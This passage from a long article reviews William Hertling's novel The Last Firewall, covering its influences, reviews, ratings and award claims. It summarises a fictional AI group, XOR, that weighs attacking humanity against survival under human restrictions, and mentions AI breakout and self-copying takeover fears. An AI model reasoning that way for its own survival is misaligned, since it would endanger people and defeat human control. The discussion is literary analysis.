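The March 2014 essay also mentions *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary maker James Barrat, which came out shortly after *The Last Firewall*. Barrat popularised the argument about drives, which Macmillan's page for the book summarises as the claim that human-level AI will have "survival drives much like our own". That summary is a little misleading, since Omohundro's chess robot protects itself without fearing anything. Sid Perkins, reviewing the book for Science News, reported Barrat's fear that ruthless self-copying AIs would fill the planet and eventually the galaxy. Scientific American's reviewer took the risk seriously but found the book weak on solutions.

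Hertling's next novel, *The Turing Exception*, has a much more Barrat-like enemy, though Barrat may not be the only influence. In the same essay, Hertling recommended Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* for its argument that AIs would probably try to wipe out humans pre-emptively, which is very nearly the plot of *The Turing Exception*.

After the American ban, which only China joins, a disaster strikes South Florida. According to the blurb reprinted on the blog The Cult of Me (2016), runaway nanotechnology destroyed Miami, while Fourmilab describes the beginnings of an AI breakout and an American response to it. Governments then limit AIs everywhere to Class II, leaving the strongest with a fraction of the intelligence they remember having. Many AIs turn to XOR, an underground AI group named after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is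 true. In Hertling's summary, the group calculates that Earth has room for AIs or humans, but not both.

XOR constantly simulates whether AIs are more likely to survive if they attack or if they wait, and it strikes when attacking becomes the better option. If it estimates that AIs have a 40 percent chance of surviving a war and a 70 percent chance of surviving under human rule, it waits. If new restrictions cut their chance under human rule to 30 percent, it attacks, even though it is no stronger. But restrictions also weaken AIs, and if the same rules cut their chance in a war to 25 percent, XOR keeps waiting. Whether a crackdown makes people safer therefore depends on which chance falls faster, and the governments in the novel appear to get this wrong.

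This is a better account of takeover than Adam's story. XOR's members have grievances, but their decision to attack would make sense without those grievances. An AI that breaks out in the African desert is even closer to Omohundro's argument, since it uses solar power to start turning the Earth into computing material. Fourmilab suggests that by then the AIs have nothing left to negotiate. The Institute might once have satisfied Adam with a better licence, but XOR has watched humans cripple AIs that had done nothing wrong, and has little reason to believe humans' promises.

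## How did technologists and other readers receive the book?

People in the technology business praised *The Last Firewall* most warmly, and at least two of them were connected to Hertling. Most other readers also enjoyed the book, though they often found fault with its characters and proofreading. There is almost no sign that AI safety researchers have used it.

### Brad Feld's review

Brad Feld, a managing director of the venture capital firm Foundry Group, read a near-final draft and reviewed it on his blog in June 2013, two months before publication. He called the book "spectacular" and Hertling his favourite writer of "near term" science fiction. He rated the novel as highly as *Daemon*, Daniel Suarez's thriller about a computer program that carries out its creator's plans after his death.

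Feld used "near term" to mean within the next 20 years. A novel set in 2035 missed that limit by two years, but the date mattered less to him than having technology close to what already existed and characters he could get excited about. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* had been his favourites in this category until Suarez's books displaced them. He still thought both men were amazing writers, but felt their books had become too "high concept", with science too abstract to be accessible.

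Feld had a small personal stake in the novel, since the minor character who shares his name is based on him. He mentioned this in a later post about *The Turing Exception*, but not in the review. The character probably wasn't the source of his enthusiasm, because he had been writing about Hertling's work since February 2012.

In the review, Feld told anyone who wanted to understand the future to read books like this one. He was more cautious in the later post, which he wrote after reading Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Some of Asimov's predictions from 1950 were roughly right but many were wrong, and Feld concluded that nobody knows where things are heading. He also noticed that Asimov's laws and Hertling's reputation system both eventually break or become hard to predict. That similarity is a better reason to read the novel than its accuracy, which Feld said nobody could judge until the 2040s.

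### The endorsements

Feld also supplied one of the six blurbs that Hertling printed as "early praise" when he announced the book. Three of the others came from technology executives. Harper Reed had been chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and of Threadless, an online T-shirt company. Ben Huh was chief executive of Cheezburger, which published funny cat pictures, and Mat Ellis had founded Cloudability, a Portland company that helped businesses control cloud computing costs.

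The remaining two, Gene Kim and Jake F. Simons, were authors. Kim had co-written *The Phoenix Project*, a novel about a corporate IT department, and Simons had written *Wingman* and *Train Wreck*. Simons described the book as the child of William Gibson and Tom Clancy, with karate lessons from Walter Jon Williams.

Reed found the novel's future "both inviting and alarming", which fits a world with no poverty and hackable brains. Ellis called the book "prescient", though in 2013 he could only have meant that it seemed plausible. Kim promised "a phenomenal ride" through a world without scarcity, with people caught between rogue AIs.

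Blurbs like these are advertising. An author or publisher asks for them and prints the good ones, so readers can't tell how many people disliked the book or never replied. Hertling has said that he sent his work to programmers, technology executives and venture capitalists instead of the usual science fiction reviewers, which explains the unusual mix of endorsers. Kim also had a professional connection to Hertling, having co-founded Tripwire, a security software company where Hertling was once director of engineering.

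A biography of Hertling on the book site Binge Books lists two more endorsers, the "cyborg anthropologist" Amber Case and Chris Anderson, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired* who then ran a drone company. It also quotes *Wired* as calling Hertling's work "chilling and compelling", but the magazine was describing *Avogadro Corp*. The blurbs show that several people who built or financed technology were willing to endorse the novel, though none of them was known for research on AI.

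### Independent reviews

Independent reviewers disagreed about whether the third book was an improvement. Giulio Prisco, who reviewed it in September 2013, thought it was the best of the three. Hertling similarly told new readers that it was the most accessible and polished.

Mal Warwick, who reviews books on his own site, thought the opposite. He had greatly enjoyed the first two novels, though he considered neither particularly well written. He gave *The Last Firewall* three out of five and called it "a disappointment", mainly because of errors he thought a good editor would have caught.

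Of the three reviews, John Walker's, from November 2016, is the most interesting for anyone who cares about AI. Walker was a technologist who co-founded the software company Autodesk, but he wrote about the book as an ordinary reader working through the series. On Fourmilab, he described it as exploring a completely wired world before moving to a "full-on shoot-em-up battle", with weapons that would suit a big effects film. He had no complaints about the prose. He was most interested in whether people may keep intelligent machines subordinate, an arrangement he compared to slavery.

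### Errors and bad Japanese

Warwick's list of faults includes both mistakes and matters of taste. The mistakes include the inconsistency about Cat's age and a character's wound that is sometimes in his leg and sometimes in his arm. The matters of taste are that the characters practise martial arts, talk about *qi* (life energy in Chinese tradition) and eat Japanese food almost wherever they are, which a reader may well find tiresome.

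Other readers also noticed proofreading errors. A LibraryThing reader caught a few typos, mostly near the end, and a Goodreads reader who loved the book thought the lack of professional editing still showed, though less than in the first two books. The worst error was the four paragraphs missing from the first paperback printing, but it affected few people because most early buyers had the Kindle edition. When Hertling apologised for the missing text, he said he had also found some smaller mistakes and would correct them, so later buyers may have had a cleaner text than the first reviewers.

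Warwick says Hertling should have hired an editor. Hertling says he reads each of his novels close to twenty times before it is finished, which may be part of the problem, since authors tend to see what they meant to write. He seems to have had a copy-editing stage by the fourth book, because Feld describes his advance draft as "pre-copyedited".

The faulty Japanese is harder to excuse because it affects a major character. Shizoko, the AI who spots the pattern of murders, is male, but names ending in *-ko* normally belong to women. The LibraryThing reader checked this with a friend and wrote about it on her blog, where Hertling acknowledged the mistake. She also wondered why several characters who aren't Japanese swear in Japanese.

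In the angriest review of the novel's Japanese, from 2023, Corina called the spoken lines "so bad it was honestly offensive". She says that in one restaurant scene a hostess, presumably a native speaker, refers to two guests as if they were objects. Japanese has different counting words for people and things, so Hertling may have picked the wrong one. Corina finished the novel only to point out the errors to her dog, and she recommended paying someone twenty dollars to check the language next time.

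### Characters and technology

Feld put Hertling above Gibson partly because of his characters, but the characters were what many other readers liked least. Benjamin, a Goodreads reader, called Cat a "swiss army knife character", with a tool for every situation. By the end he no longer cared what happened to her or the others and only wanted to know how the story came out. Bill Krieger found the dialogue stilted and the places barely described. Another reader pointed out that characters keep explaining the basics of AI to the world's leading AI experts.

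Feld's view has some support. One reader thought the characters were better developed than in the earlier books, and another called them well rounded, though she had won her copy in a giveaway. Cat may be easier to care about than the people in a very abstract novel but still thin compared with the characters in a good one, so both opinions can be reasonable.

Readers also disagreed about where the book goes wrong. Benjamin thought Hertling lost control of the pace somewhere in the second half, while Krieger thought the second half was definitely better than the first. As a nod to Suarez and Naam, the novel puts their names on a building in Tucson, which a reader who gave the book two and a half stars sourly joked was a suitable tribute to "the author's betters".

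Readers who worked with technology disagreed about how well the book handled it. A former robotics engineer, who started work three hours late to finish the book, wrote that Hertling understands the field and most people don't. A reader in IT who had once worked on AI said that the technical explanations made the story more credible. But a self-described "tech guy" guessed that a quarter of the book was gibberish, with jargon that sounded right but meant nothing. Krieger, who called it a "techie" book, wished that its technology were smarter.

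These readers may have been judging different things. Hertling's general ideas, such as AIs that learn their behaviour and hackable implants, are easy to follow and fairly plausible. His fight scenes are much harder to believe, because Cat does things with network traffic that no real system allows. An engineer who cares about the general ideas can enjoy the book, but stopping to check the fight scenes will spoil it.

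### What the Goodreads ratings show

In March 2026, the novel had 3,623 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 4.0 out of 5.

| Stars | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,194 | 33% |
| 4 | 1,484 | 41% |
| 3 | 730 | 20% |
| 2 | 164 | 5% |
| 1 | 51 | 1% |

Almost three-quarters of these raters gave the book four or five stars, and only about 6 percent gave it one or two. The harsh reviews therefore don't reflect how most raters felt.

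The average rating is less reliable than the number of ratings suggests, because readers chose whether to rate the book, and people who like a book may be more willing to do so. With a random sample of readers that size, the average would probably be within 0.03 stars of the true figure. If half of a novel's readers would give it five stars and the other half two, the true average is 3.5. But if 40 percent of the first group and only 10 percent of the second rate it, the site will show an average of 4.4, and collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

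A third novel also tends to get higher ratings because people who disliked *Avogadro Corp* mostly didn't continue the series. Some readers did start with *The Last Firewall*, and several of them said it worked perfectly well alone. The ratings are good evidence that people who like this sort of thriller tend to like this one. They aren't evidence of whether Hertling is right about AI, since a reader can give five stars for the action.

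### The Prometheus Award

According to the Binge Books biography, *The Last Firewall* was a nominee for the Prometheus Award for Best Novel, as were *A.I. Apocalypse* and *The Turing Exception*. The Libertarian Futurist Society gives this award each year to a novel it considers pro-freedom. Nomination by members is only the first stage, after which a committee picks a few finalists.

The society's own announcements support the claim for the other two novels but not for this one. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (2013) lists *A.I. Apocalypse* among twelve nominees but not among the five finalists. Hertling (2013), in *prometheus award finalists*, took this well, since several of the finalists were among his favourite novels of the year. The society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Chosen for Best Novel* (2016) lists *The Turing Exception* among fourteen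 nominees but not among the finalists. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was also nominated that year and missed the final list.

*The Last Firewall* came out in August 2013, so it should have been eligible for the 2014 Prometheus Award. *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (2014) lists all nine nominees, and Hertling's book isn't among them. Ramez Naam's *Nexus* and Cory Doctorow's *Homeland* tied for the prize. The novel is also missing from the ten nominees in *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (2015), so it wasn't nominated late that year.

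The biography is therefore almost certainly wrong. Someone may have submitted the novel for consideration, the step before nomination, or whoever wrote the biography may have confused the books. The Lifeboat Foundation's *William Hertling, MSc, MBA* lists a nomination only for *A.I. Apocalypse*, although it also mentions *The Last Firewall*. *The Last Firewall* did win a bronze medal in the 2014 Independent Publisher Book Awards.

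### Did AI safety researchers use it?

Simple searches of research preprints and of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, turn up no work that uses *The Last Firewall*. A teacher may have assigned it, but course reading lists are scattered and harder to search. Investors and executives praised the novel, but there is no evidence that it influenced the field.

Some people interested in the dangers of technology knew of Hertling. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, carries his biography, and Brian Barnett reviewed the whole series for the Potomac Institute, a science policy think tank. Neither the biography nor the review shows that anyone changed a research plan or a policy because of him.

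The closest thing to a research use involves a different book in the series. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) built a test of machine ethics from 824 works of science fiction and popular science. They had a language model list stories in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, describe each decision and invent alternatives. The model then wrote rules that would encourage the better choices. On the questions where human judges agreed, the decisions in the original works matched human values 21.2 percent of the time. A current model that followed some of the generated rules scored 95.8 percent.

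The list includes *Avogadro Corp*, *Daemon* and *Nexus*, but not *The Last Firewall*. Even for *Avogadro Corp*, inclusion is a very slight kind of influence. The dataset has about eleven questions per work on average, and the model generated them from what it had learned in training, without processing the books themselves, so nobody on the project needed to have read Hertling. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that some details may be wrong. The model's selection of stories with robots or AIs was also loose, and included the fantasy novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*.
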